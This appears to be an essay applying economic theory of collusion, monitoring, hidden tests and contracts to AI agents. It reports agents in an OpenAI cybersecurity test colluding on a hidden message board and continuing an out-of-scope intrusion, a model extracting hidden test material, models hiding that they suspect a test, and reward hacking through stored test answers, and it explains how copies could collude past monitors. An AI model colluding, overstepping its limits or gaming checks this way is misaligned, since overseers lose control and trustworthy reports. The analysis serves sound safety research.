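The isolation was incomplete because the agents all installed software from one shared store, where ordinary permissions let any of them leave messages. They also had no honest way out of an impossible task, such as a right of appeal. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that there was no user to notify, and another that it was not its task to report exposed passwords. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

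OpenAI's staff had warnings but no rule that made them stop the test. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On June 27, an alert led responders to an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests after an outage in early July. When it resumed them on July 7, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

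These gaps are facts, but the claim that better rules would have prevented the intrusion is an interpretation. Törnberg (2026) makes this claim in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, arguing that the same agents can produce very different results under different institutions. Nobody has tested it by rerunning the test with solvable tasks or a reporting channel. Training also played a part. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of its models, including the main one in the incident, for improvised communication, and that serious cases became more common during one of the training runs behind that model.

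### Paying a monitor more than a bribe

Economists usually explain collusion by what the parties can pay each other. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) added a monitor to the standard model of a principal and an agent. The monitor sometimes finds evidence that the agent wants to keep from the principal. The monitor can hide this evidence but cannot forge any, and the agent can pay the monitor to stay silent. The principal can prevent this by paying the monitor at least as much for the evidence as the agent could offer for silence.

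Suppose a coder in the software firm has left a fault in a program and will lose a bonus of 10 if the reviewer reports it. He can offer the reviewer a favour worth up to 10 to stay quiet, but the favour loses some of its value because they have to disguise it. If it loses a fifth, the reviewer receives at most 8, so the firm must pay at least 8 for a report. If it loses half, 5 is enough. The firm could also halve the bonus, which would reduce the necessary reward from 8 to 4 in the first case.

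The reward can also be too high. The reviewer could ask the coder to plant a fault, then report it himself and share the reward with the coder. The coder would want 10 to make up for his lost bonus, and the reviewer would have to spend 12.5 to get 10 to him, so any reward above 12.5 would make this scheme profitable.

Heavier penalties make an agent willing to pay a larger bribe. In the earlier audit example, an engineer caught hacking gave back 10 and paid a fine of 40. The reviewer's silence is worth 50 to him, and the reviewer needs a reward of 40 to refuse the bribe. With a fine of 990, the reviewer would need 800. The firm can pay this out of the fine if the engineer can afford it, but a reward of 800 also gives the reviewer a strong reason to accuse honest engineers. A firm that relies on such rewards has to verify each report, because Tirole rules out false accusations by assuming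 that the monitor cannot forge evidence.

### Agents that hide information from each other

Agents can also agree among themselves on what to tell the principal. A mechanism is collusion-proof if no group of agents can gain from a side agreement that its own members would keep. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) studies agents who have secrets from one another as well as from the principal, which makes it harder for them to reach an agreement. For example, two contractors may want one of them to drop out of an auction so that the other can charge more. The one that drops out should receive the profit it gives up, but only it knows the amount, and it has a reason to exaggerate.

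This difficulty does not always protect the principal. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), Laffont and Martimort considered agents whose private information is related, like that of two reviewers who read the same code. The principal can achieve the ideal outcome by comparing the agents' reports if they act separately, but even the best collusion-proof mechanism usually falls short of that outcome if they can make side agreements. The peer-prediction scheme of Bergemann and colleagues relies on such comparisons. In the case where the firm had to multiply the scores by 50,000, the reviewers would have had much to gain by coordinating.

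### Why copies may not need an agreement

Copies of one AI model may coordinate without payments, messages or promises. Suppose two copies review the same program and both notice a hack. If both approve the program, each earns 5 points, and if both report the hack, each earns 4. If only one reports it, that copy earns 7 and the other earns nothing. Reporting earns more whatever the other copy does, so independent reviewers should report. But two copies with the same training and the same input will probably make the same choice. If they do, each earns 5 by approving and only 4 by reporting.

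If a reviewer expects its copy to match its choice with probability q, approving earns 5q on average and reporting earns

4q + 7(1 − q).

Approving is better than reporting when q exceeds 87.5%. To make reporting at least as good for every value of q, the firm has to give each copy 5 or more when both report. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, but the firm has the same problem either way, because training can give every copy the same habit of approving.

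The July incident offers some evidence that agents can coordinate because they are similar. METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also appear to have independently invented the same kind of personal mailbox, about five hours apart.

METR found only a few cases of agents trading favours. Most shared discoveries freely, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the intrusion was out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI thinks the agents became willing to cooperate through training with an official tool for teamwork. Offering a monitor a reward larger than any possible bribe, as in Tirole's model, may not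 prevent collusion if the monitor would help its peers without a bribe.

### AI systems that set prices and quantities

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) found that simple learning programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than competing firms would, even though they could not communicate. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found a similar result with pricing agents based on GPT-4. Harmless-looking changes to the agents' instructions changed prices substantially, and the agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

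*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested three models much newer than GPT-4 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in a market where two firms decide how much to make of two products. The market is based on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which the price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity sold. One firm can make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse.

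If each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given what the other does, it makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market and each makes only its cheaper product, each can sell 60 units at a price of 70 and earn 1,800, about 356 more per round. They can find this arrangement by watching past quantities and profits.

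### Public rules with automatic sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared two ways to prevent collusion. One was a written prohibition in each firm's instructions, with no penalty for ignoring it. The other was a governance graph, a public document that lists the standings a firm can have, the violations that move it between them, and the sanction for each violation. In a companion paper, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for such graphs on the grounds that AI agents that behave well individually can still end up colluding when they interact.

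In the experiment, a program that used fixed thresholds rather than an AI model checked for signs of collusion, such as a firm specialising in one product or dominating its market. A firm that crossed the thresholds first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round. As a last resort, the program could suspend the firm from the market. A firm whose behaviour improved for two rounds earned a credit that it could use to reduce its fine. A permanent log recorded every violation and sanction.

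As with audits, a fine deters collusion only if it is likely enough. In the example above, a 35% fine takes 630 of the 1,800 profit, so it deters collusion that gains 356 only if the chance of being fined is at least 56%. At the highest fine rate, a 20% chance is enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each set of rules and rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

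| | No rule | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition had little effect overall, although the average rating for pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.9 to 3.6. The graph lowered the rating for every combination of models by punishing firms often. It issued 427 fines in total, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning, fine or other measure. Most firms therefore seem to have changed course after a sanction instead of avoiding collusion from the start.

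These ratings may overstate the improvement, because the program that imposed the fines used much the same measures as the rating of collusion. A firm could satisfy both by spreading its production across the two products, whatever happened to prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game the thresholds. Average total profit fell by 16%, but the fines themselves may account for some of that drop.

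The rating can also misclassify efficient specialisation as collusion. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the firms often settled at about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. At those quantities the price would be 57.5, below the 63 that two competing firms would charge, yet the rating would classify the outcome as severe collusion. Judging the rules by the prices customers pay would be a better test.

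It is also unclear how much the fines mattered. Under the graph, each firm received a notice every round with its current standing and advice on how to recover, whereas the written prohibition never changed. An experimenter could separate the two effects by sending the notices without collecting fines.

### Separating and rotating members

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists methods that human institutions use against collusion, including fines, audits, staff rotation and leniency. Törnberg also proposes that AI reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and that they record their verdicts before seeing one another's. This should reduce both the shared habits that let copies coordinate and the overlap in their honest mistakes.

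Using different models does little to prevent collusion if they all profit from it. In the market experiment, with no rule in place, firms run by two different models had an average collusion rating of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for firms run by the same model. Using a different model is therefore most useful for monitors, because the principal can keep their rewards independent of the work they check.

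METR's investigation shows how hard it can be to separate reviewers from the agents they review. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR noticed no specific lies but could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

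Rotation deters agents from trading favours over time. Suppose a reviewer gives up a reward of 5 by hiding a fault in a coder's work, and expects a favour worth 8 the next time they work together. If they always work together, the reviewer gains by hiding the fault. If the firm picks the reviewer at random from ten, they have a one in ten chance of working together next time, so the expected favour is worth only 0.8, less than the reward given up. In a laboratory experiment, *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Abbink found less bribery when he randomly re-matched participants than when the same pairs stayed together.

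This protection disappears if the ten reviewers are copies that treat a favour to one as a favour to all. It would also do little against agents like those in the July incident, which helped others without expecting anything in return. Rotation can also weaken review, because a reviewer who is new to a program is more likely to miss its faults.

### Leniency for the first to report

Competition authorities often promise immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller studied 20 years of American cases and found patterns consistent with the policy exposing existing cartels and discouraging new ones.

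Suppose two agents in the software firm carry out a hack together, and each faces the same gain of 10 and fine of 40 as the engineer in the audit example. With a 10% chance of detection, each gains 5 on average if both stay silent. An agent that confesses under an immunity rule gives back its gain but pays no fine, so it ends up with zero. It will therefore stay silent if it expects its partner to do the same, but it does better to confess if it expects its partner to confess first, because it would lose 40 by staying silent.

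The firm can make confession the better choice in both cases by adding a reward of more than 5, paid from the partner's fine. The reward must also stay below 40, or the two agents could profit by hacking together and taking turns to confess.

Leniency for the first to report works less well against copies that choose alike. With a reward of 6, both copies would confess at the same moment, and one would receive 6 while the other paid 40. Each would lose 17 on average, compared with a gain of 5 from silence. If the firm instead rewarded both, they could commit hacks just to confess to them. The firm could make silence worse than immunity by raising the chance of detection above 20%, but then the hack would lose money on average even without leniency, so leniency would add little.

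### What limits on communication destroy

The most direct way to prevent collusion is to stop agents from communicating. This makes sense in a test of what each agent can do alone, but in ordinary work agents often have to share information. OpenAI trains its models to divide up tasks and exchange results, and it does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself. In the scenarios Cobben and colleagues tested, letting players exchange messages raised the share of best outcomes, although it also led to more crashes in games of Chicken.

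In the software firm, one AI agent might change how the program stores delivery dates while another changes the page that displays them. If the agents cannot communicate, they may assume different date formats, and the page will fail even though both agents' tests pass. Suppose communication prevents 20 such failures per 100 joint changes, and each failure costs 5 to repair. Banning messages would then cost the firm 100 in repairs. If communication also lets the agents arrange two hacks that cost 30 each, the ban would save only 60. The ban would be worthwhile only if each hack cost more than 50.

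The firm can avoid much of this loss by restricting messages according to the agents' roles. Two coders need to discuss date formats, but a coder has little reason to contact its reviewer except through an appeal that the firm can read. A log of permitted messages helps a monitor spot collusion, though agents may hide signals in ordinary text. Agents can also coordinate through the work itself, which a ban on messages cannot prevent. In the market experiment, the firms never exchanged messages, yet half of the runs without rules ended in severe collusion.

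Restrictions on communication can also silence agents that object to misconduct. During the July incident, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the others on the message board for their consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it amounted to manipulating a person outside the test, and the first agent complied. Both were already breaking the rules by using the board, but it was the only place where either could object. A firm that closes such channels should give its agents a person or an independent monitor to contact instead.

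## Should agents know how they will be judged?

Agents should usually know the standard they have to meet, because otherwise honest agents have to guess what the principal wants. But they usually shouldn't know which part of their work the principal will check, since not knowing gives them a reason to do all of it well if the stakes are high enough.

### When a random check beats an announced one

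In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares school tests to speed checks. If police announce where they will wait, drivers slow down there but not elsewhere. In a simplified version, an agent has two tasks that each take effort worth 3. The principal checks one of them and imposes a penalty if the agent hasn't done it.

| Penalty | Announced check | Random check |
|---|---|---|
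| 5 | Agent does one task | Agent does neither |
| 8 | Agent does one task | Agent does both |

If an agent has two tasks and knows which one the principal will check, it does that one and skips the other. If the check is random, the expected penalty for skipping a task is half the full penalty. Suppose each task takes 3 units of effort. With a penalty of 5, the expected penalty is 2.5, which is less than the effort saved, so the agent skips both tasks. With a penalty of 8, it is 4, so the agent does both. Secrecy therefore helps only if the penalty exceeds 6. With ten tasks and one check, the penalty would have to exceed 30.

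The threshold also depends on the agent. With a penalty of 5, a quick pupil who can learn each topic for an effort of 2 will study both topics for a random test, while a slow pupil who needs 3 will study neither. Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard. In a mixed class, the slow pupils learn nothing for a random test, so it produces more learning overall than an announced one only if more than half the pupils are quick.

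A principal can also announce where checks will be frequent without saying exactly what it will check. Suppose drivers slow down only if the chance of a check is at least 60%, but the police can check only 30% of them. If the police spread their checks evenly, nobody slows down. If they instead announce a crackdown on a randomly chosen half of the roads, they can check 60% of the drivers there and slow half the traffic. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime.

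### Secret weights

Agents who know the weights used to score them are tempted to concentrate on whatever raises the score with the least effort. The magazine U.S. News published the weights it used to rank American law schools, and some schools cut their full-time enrolment to raise median entry scores or created jobs for their own graduates. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, recount this case and examine when keeping weights secret is worth the drawbacks.

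In their model, an agent works on two tasks and finds one easier, but the principal doesn't know which. She wants a balance of both. If she rewards both equally, he puts all his effort into the easier one. Offering him a choice of pay schemes doesn't solve this, because a scheme that pays extra for one task is most attractive to an agent who finds that task easy.

She can instead promise that a coin toss will decide which task earns more, and reveal the result only after he has done the work. An agent who dislikes risk then evens out his efforts so that less depends on the coin. If only the winning task earns anything, the gap between his two efforts is

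ln(λ)/(rβ),

as long as he works on both. Here λ is the cost of effort on the harder task relative to the easier one, r is his aversion to risk, and β is the pay per unit of measured work. Suppose the harder task costs 20% more (λ = 1.2) and β is 1. If r is 2, he puts 64% as much effort into the harder task as into the easier one. If r is 4, he puts in 80% as much. If he is indifferent to risk, he ignores the harder task, just as he would with known weights.

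The principal has to compensate him for the extra risk. With r at 2, he would give up about 1% of his performance pay to avoid the coin toss itself. Random measurement error matters more than the toss, because his pay now depends on one measure and errors in the two measures no longer average out. If those errors are independent, he would give up about 2.4 times as much to avoid them as he would under a known, equal reward that produced the same overall effort.

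Known weights are better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, if she doesn't care enough about balance, or if he hardly minds risk. Secret weights can be better if she values balance and he finds the tasks almost equally hard, or if he strongly dislikes risk and the measures are accurate. Ederer and colleagues prove that, in the limit, secret weights serve her as well as knowing his preferences would.

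This argument doesn't carry over easily to AI training, which normally aims for the highest average reward. Random weights then have the same effect as their average, and the agent still favours the easier task. A developer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, so that neglecting either task lowers the reward. Lazear's random check doesn't have this limitation, because it works on agents indifferent to risk.

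### Tests that agents can fake

A pupil who prepares for Lazear's test learns something, but some preparation only makes the agent look better. European banks, for example, report their leverage ratio (capital relative to total assets) every quarter and their liquidity ratio (liquid assets relative to expected cash outflows) every month. Some banks reduce their liquid assets just before the end of the quarter to improve the leverage ratio, then replenish them.

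In *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, Qiu and Shan (2026) study how to arrange two such tests. They assume that an agent can change its appearance before each test, that larger changes cost more, and that the agent gains only if it passes both. The tester wants to pass as many qualified agents as possible without ever passing an unqualified one. The tester also has to know how much faking costs the agent and how much passing is worth to it.

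Suppose an agent gains 10 by passing and loses 1 for each point it fakes, and the true standard is 60. A pass mark of 70 keeps out everyone below 60, because they would lose more than 10 by faking their way to 70. Agents at 60 or above can still pass, though those below 70 have to fake the difference.

If the standard is 60 in each of two subjects and the tester sets the pass marks at 70, some qualified agents will fail. Suppose the effort needed to fake both scores at once equals the straight-line distance between the true and the faked scores. An agent with 62 in each subject would then need an effort of √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3, to pass, so it doesn't try.

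Qiu and Shan's remedy is to personalise the tests by offering a second procedure and asking each agent beforehand which it prefers. Here, the second procedure first checks that the agent scores at least as high in subject B as in subject A, then requires 70 in subject A. The agent with 62 in each passes the first test without faking and fakes 8 points to pass the second. The tester doesn't need to verify the agent's stated preference, because no unqualified agent can gain from either procedure. Together, the two procedures admit every qualified agent.

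The order of the tests affects how much an agent must fake to pass. An unqualified agent with 72 in A and 59 in B could pass the strict test first without faking, then even out its scores to pass the comparison at a cost of 9.2. If the comparison comes first, passing both costs it at least 11.2. A joint testing body can require the comparison first, while independent bodies let the agent choose the order. But if the best tests are the true standards with higher pass marks, letting agents choose helps more of the qualified ones pass. For other kinds of test, the better arrangement depends on the mix of agents.

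A secret random order makes faking harder because an agent has to satisfy both tests at once. It also makes passing harder for qualified agents who need to fake a few points to clear the strict pass marks. Qiu and Shan prove that when everyone faces the same procedure, a known, fixed order with suitably strict tests is at least as good as any random order. They reach the opposite conclusion when preparing for the tests makes agents better at the work. Under a mild geometric condition, a secret random order then achieves the best possible result with tests no stricter than the true standards.

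Strict pass marks also fail when faking is easy. If faking cost 0.2 per point, the pass mark in the example would have to be 110, above the test's maximum of 100. The software firm's stored test answers are close to this case.

### Why hidden tests wear out

The firm can defeat stored answers by keeping some tests hidden. If it draws ten hidden tests from real orders, the honest repair should pass about nine and the stored answers almost none. The firm has to keep these tests out of the agent's reach, since GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden material during METR's evaluation. The firm can also pick one of four verifiers at random for each submission, so that a trick that gets past only one of them works a quarter of the time. Random selection doesn't stop a trick that gets past all four.

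Each score that the firm reports reveals a little about a hidden test. Suppose the test consists of 100 yes-or-no questions. An agent can submit any set of answers, then change one at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After about 100 submissions it can work out every answer. Repeated use can also make scores misleading when nobody tries to cheat. If 100 versions of a model guess at random, the best will probably score about 62, but a developer who keeps that version has a model no better than the others. Using the hidden score as a training reward has a similar effect, because training favours whatever happens to suit those particular questions.

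*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points to two remedies from earlier research. A staircase leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, so changing a single answer reveals nothing. A reusable holdout compares results on public and hidden data, and reveals the hidden result, with random noise added, only when the two differ noticeably. Both methods keep the questions secret for longer, but the firm will eventually need new ones.

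Answers can also leak through other channels. Anthropic's original checks missed 11 more unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. After Anthropic found and removed these leaks, the model still solved eight of the 11 problems, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Models that recognise tests

A hidden test is of little use if the agent can tell it from ordinary work. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, and games every task it takes to be real. It will game 10% of the tests and 95% of the real tasks.

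*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 AI models 746 records of conversations and agent work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Depending on the model, they rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model tested did best in each of the three commercial families, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall. Developers have since released newer models.

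Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. This assumes that the models answered honestly. Counting only the cases where a model mentions a test would give too low a figure. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers examining the model's internal activity found clear signs that it suspected a test in 6.8% of its turns. In about 96% of those turns, it didn't say so.

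Such suspicions can affect behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of test awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with misuse, according to the model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look safer than it is. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in real use as well.

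Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real use. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 labelled OpenAI's existing tests as tests 99.72% of the time. It gave the same label to simulated real use 5.12% of the time and to real traffic about 5.38% of the time, so it hardly distinguished the two. These are OpenAI's own figures for an older model.

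More recently, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness limits what the model's alignment tests show. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra recognised tests substantially more often than Sol did, judging by their written reasoning. Some of Astra's better results in alignment tests could therefore have come from recognising that it was being tested.

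A firm can avoid this problem by waiting until the agent has finished its real work before choosing which parts to check, because the agent has no artificial task to recognise. But these checks can't replace testing before release, and they come too late to prevent the harm from a single serious failure.

### Publishing the standard and concealing the sample

Agents have good reasons to want a public standard. Without one, they cannot show that a score is wrong, and those with contacts inside the organisation have an unfair advantage. Outsiders also cannot check whether the criteria make sense. Secrecy may hide a bad measure that the principal would be embarrassed to defend.

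Keeping a standard secret can also penalize honest work. In the software firm, an honest repair passes about nine of ten hidden tests if the agent knows the required date format. If the firm keeps the format secret and honest agents guess it correctly half the time, their average falls to about 4.5. The stored answers fail almost every hidden test either way, so the secrecy lowers the reward for honest work without exposing more hacks.

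A public standard doesn't have to list every case. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that vague standards are harder to exploit than precise rules, for example in taxation. The software firm could publish a broad requirement that customers must see the correct delivery date in the stated format, with some worked examples. Kim and colleagues propose combining public and private evaluation. The firm could use public tests to teach agents what it wants and base most of the reward on private tests.

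Appeals make it harder to keep the sample secret. An agent needs to see a failed test to contest it, but the firm can no longer rely on a test it has revealed. A firm with 500 hidden tests that reveals 20 a month will run out in 25 months. It could instead let an independent reviewer examine the disputed test and rule on the appeal. That would keep the test secret, but the agent would have to accept a ruling on evidence it has never seen.

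## Who should change the rules when a loophole is found?

Rule-makers can only forbid what they have thought of, and both people and AI agents find moves that nobody foresaw. A principal can prepare by choosing rewards that work fairly well whatever the agents discover. She can also change the rules after a loophole appears, but then somebody needs the power to do so, and the agents have a reason to influence that person.

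### Paying a fixed share of the result

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who knows only some of the actions an agent can take. She judges each contract by the least it could earn her, whatever else the agent can do. Carroll proved that no single contract guarantees her more than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

Suppose the software firm hires a contractor and knows one way to do the job, which brings in 100 and takes effort he values at 25. If the firm pays him half of what the job brings in, he gains 50 − 25 = 25. He will switch to a method the firm didn't foresee only if he gains at least as much from it. Even if that method takes no effort, his half must be at least 25, so the job must bring in at least 50 and leave the firm at least 25.

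Suppose the firm instead offers a bonus of 50 for bringing in at least 50. The firm would pay the same as before if he used the known method. But if he found an effortless trick that brought in exactly 50, he would collect all of it and the firm would get nothing.

If the known method brings in y and costs the agent c, the best share and the guarantee are

share = √(c/y), guarantee = (√y − √c)².

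With y = 100 and a cost to the contractor of c = 25, the firm pays him a share of one half and is guaranteed 25. If the job cost him only 4, the firm would pay him a 20% share and be guaranteed 64.

In the theorem, the principal knows very little about what the agent will do, but she knows the least he can gain, because he can always use the method she knows. This guarantees her a minimum only if her income is tied to his. Carroll shows that any other contract's guarantee also depends on a straight-line relation between the two incomes, and that a contract that follows the line exactly does at least as well.

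This caution costs the firm almost 25 if the contractor has no options beyond those it knows about. The firm earns 50, but had it known this in advance, it could have kept almost 75 by paying him just over 25. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that the principal can improve her guarantee, sometimes enormously, by choosing the share at random while keeping every possible contract linear. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a variant in which the principal knows the cost and average result of every action but not how much the results vary. Linear contracts are also the safest choice there. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the most she can lose in that setting, compared with the ideal contract, grows in proportion to the number of actions.

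Carroll's theorem depends on the principal seeing the output she cares about. A share of what customers pay gives the firm some protection against unknown tricks. A share of a bonus pool that grows with tests passed doesn't protect the firm, because stored answers can pass the tests and raise the pool without producing anything.

### When an unforeseen action can do severe harm

The guarantee also depends on how bad the worst outcome can be. Carroll sets it at zero output and warns that the model doesn't suit cases where an agent might gain a lot from a harmful act, such as stealing all the output.

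Suppose the contractor could also wipe the firm's customer records and do damage worth D. The theorem still applies if the firm measures output from this new worst outcome, so it has to pay him a share of 100 + D. In effect, it pays him partly for leaving the records alone. Its best guarantee becomes

125 − 10√(100 + D),

which is positive only if D is below about 56. If he could do damage worth 1,000, the best contract would still expose the firm to a loss of about 207, and it would do better not to hire him.

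In an August 2025 research agenda, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that nobody should rule out such actions when the agent is an AI system. It asks which mechanism best balances reducing the chance of harm against keeping the model useful. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a later paper, answers part of this question. In it, a designer chooses what information to give an AI system without knowing whether it shares her aims. The best choice depends on how much weight she gives to the worst-case and best-case payoffs. UK AISI also funds Bergemann, Morris and colleagues to study the balance between capability and safety, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

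*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes changing an agent's expectations instead of its rewards. It describes an idealised agent that believes untried actions might bring a very large loss and hands control to a trusted mentor when its prospects look bad enough. If the imagined loss is large enough, the agent will provably never take an action of any given simple kind before a mentor has. For example, it would not wipe the customer records unless a mentor had already done so. The same caution could stop it from trying a useful new method, and nobody can build the agent exactly as the proof describes it.

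An AI agent learns from a penalty only after it has done the damage at least once, so heavy penalties in training don't remove the problem. The developer therefore needs a simulation where the agent can do that damage safely.

### Unforeseen moves in a team

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) extends Carroll's approach to several agents who know what they can do to one another when the principal does not. Its example is a contest in which the agent with the higher output wins a bonus. Suppose each of two engineers discovers an effortless way to take credit for the other's work. An engineer who uses it is sure to beat one who only works, so both use it, and the firm splits the bonus between them for no output.

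Dai and Toikka show that the principal can exclude such outcomes only by making each member's pay rise in step with everyone else's, even if she can measure individual performance accurately. She gets the best guarantee by paying each member a fixed share of the value the team produces. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, finds that the principal should link agents' pay even when they work independently.

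This argument for shared rewards differs from the earlier one about teammates who object to gaming, but both require the team to share the value of the result rather than a score it can fake. Team members can also still free ride. A principal with one agent can guarantee herself a profit whenever a known method is worth more than it costs, but with a team, the known methods must also be productive enough to make up for free riding.

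### Contracts with gaps

Human contracts work even though no contract can cover every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who describe reward hacking as a problem of incomplete contracts, attribute this to the institutions around the contract. Suppose an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because he knows from custom what the employer would want, and a court would probably hold him liable for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

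People can renegotiate a contract when something unexpected happens. If a worker hired to move boxes finds that they are twice as heavy as described, he can ask for more money before he continues. The developer of an AI agent can change the reward without anyone's consent, which is quicker. But the developer then doesn't hear the objections an employee would raise, which is one reason to give AI agents a right of appeal.

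In the software firm, a manager could tell an engineer that storing test answers never counted as a repair, whatever the terms of the bonus scheme, and take back the bonus. An AI agent in training receives its reward as soon as the tests pass, and the reward changes the model before anyone has read the code. The firm could have a verifier judge each submission by what a competent programmer would understand the task to mean, and only then release the reward. This would copy part of what courts do, but the verifier would have to understand the custom it applies. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly a conceptual framework, so their work identifies the missing institutions but doesn't show how to build them.

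### Loopholes that come back

A successful repair can fail years later because people no longer see the problem it fixed. The economists Philippe Jehiel and Andrew Newman model a cycle in which principals close loopholes, forget them and open them again. Principals learn from the contracts and results they see around them. While agents exploit a loophole, principals add a clause against it. Once most contracts contain the clause, evidence of the loophole disappears, and newcomers drop the clause because they see only that it costs money.

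The software firm could easily repeat this cycle. Suppose 30 of every 100 submissions would contain stored answers if nothing prevented it, and each of those submissions would cost the firm 20. A check that prevents them costs 2 per submission, so for every 100 submissions it costs 200 and saves 600. A manager who arrives a year later sees the firm spending that 200 on a check that never finds anything, and cancels it. His figures are correct, but they come from a period when the check was in force, so he can't learn from them what agents would do without it.

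Under the appeals proposal, verifiers would keep an archive of past hacks. A useful entry would record how the hack worked and which check stops it, with a working example. Before the firm drops a check or replaces its AI reviewer, it could rerun every example. If the old reviewer caught 50 archived hacks and the new one catches 30, the change would reopen 20 loopholes. An AI reviewer can also read the whole archive on its first day, which a new manager probably won't do.

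Nobody has tested such an archive. It would contain only the hacks that someone detected, and Wang and Huang observe that each repair tends to produce new gaming in places nobody was watching. Anyone who read the archive could also learn how to cheat, so the firm should keep it out of its agents' training data and prevent their tools from accessing it.

The firm can also test whether it still needs a check by dropping it for a few submissions that never reach customers. If 30% of submissions would contain stored answers without the check, the chance of seeing none in 20 is less than one in 1,000. But a clean result is weaker evidence than this suggests, because agents that learned their habits under the check may need time to rediscover that storing answers works.

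### A coding benchmark with faulty tests

Many organisations rely on public benchmarks that none of them controls. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI helped to create in 2024 and that AI developers have used to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, The Decoder reported. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the expected answer can pass a faulty test that rejects a correct solution from a model that worked the problem out.

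OpenAI could stop using the benchmark and advise others to stop, but it couldn't withdraw the benchmark, because anyone can download the problems and keep publishing scores. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed in September, about six months after the audit.

OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since the benchmark ranked its models against its competitors' models. The audit may be correct, but a developer that examines only the problems its models fail will find tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient. A benchmark would be easier to repair if an organisation that sells no models maintained it, published in advance the error rate at which the benchmark would be withdrawn, and examined passes as well as failures.

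### Seven principles for institutions of AI agents

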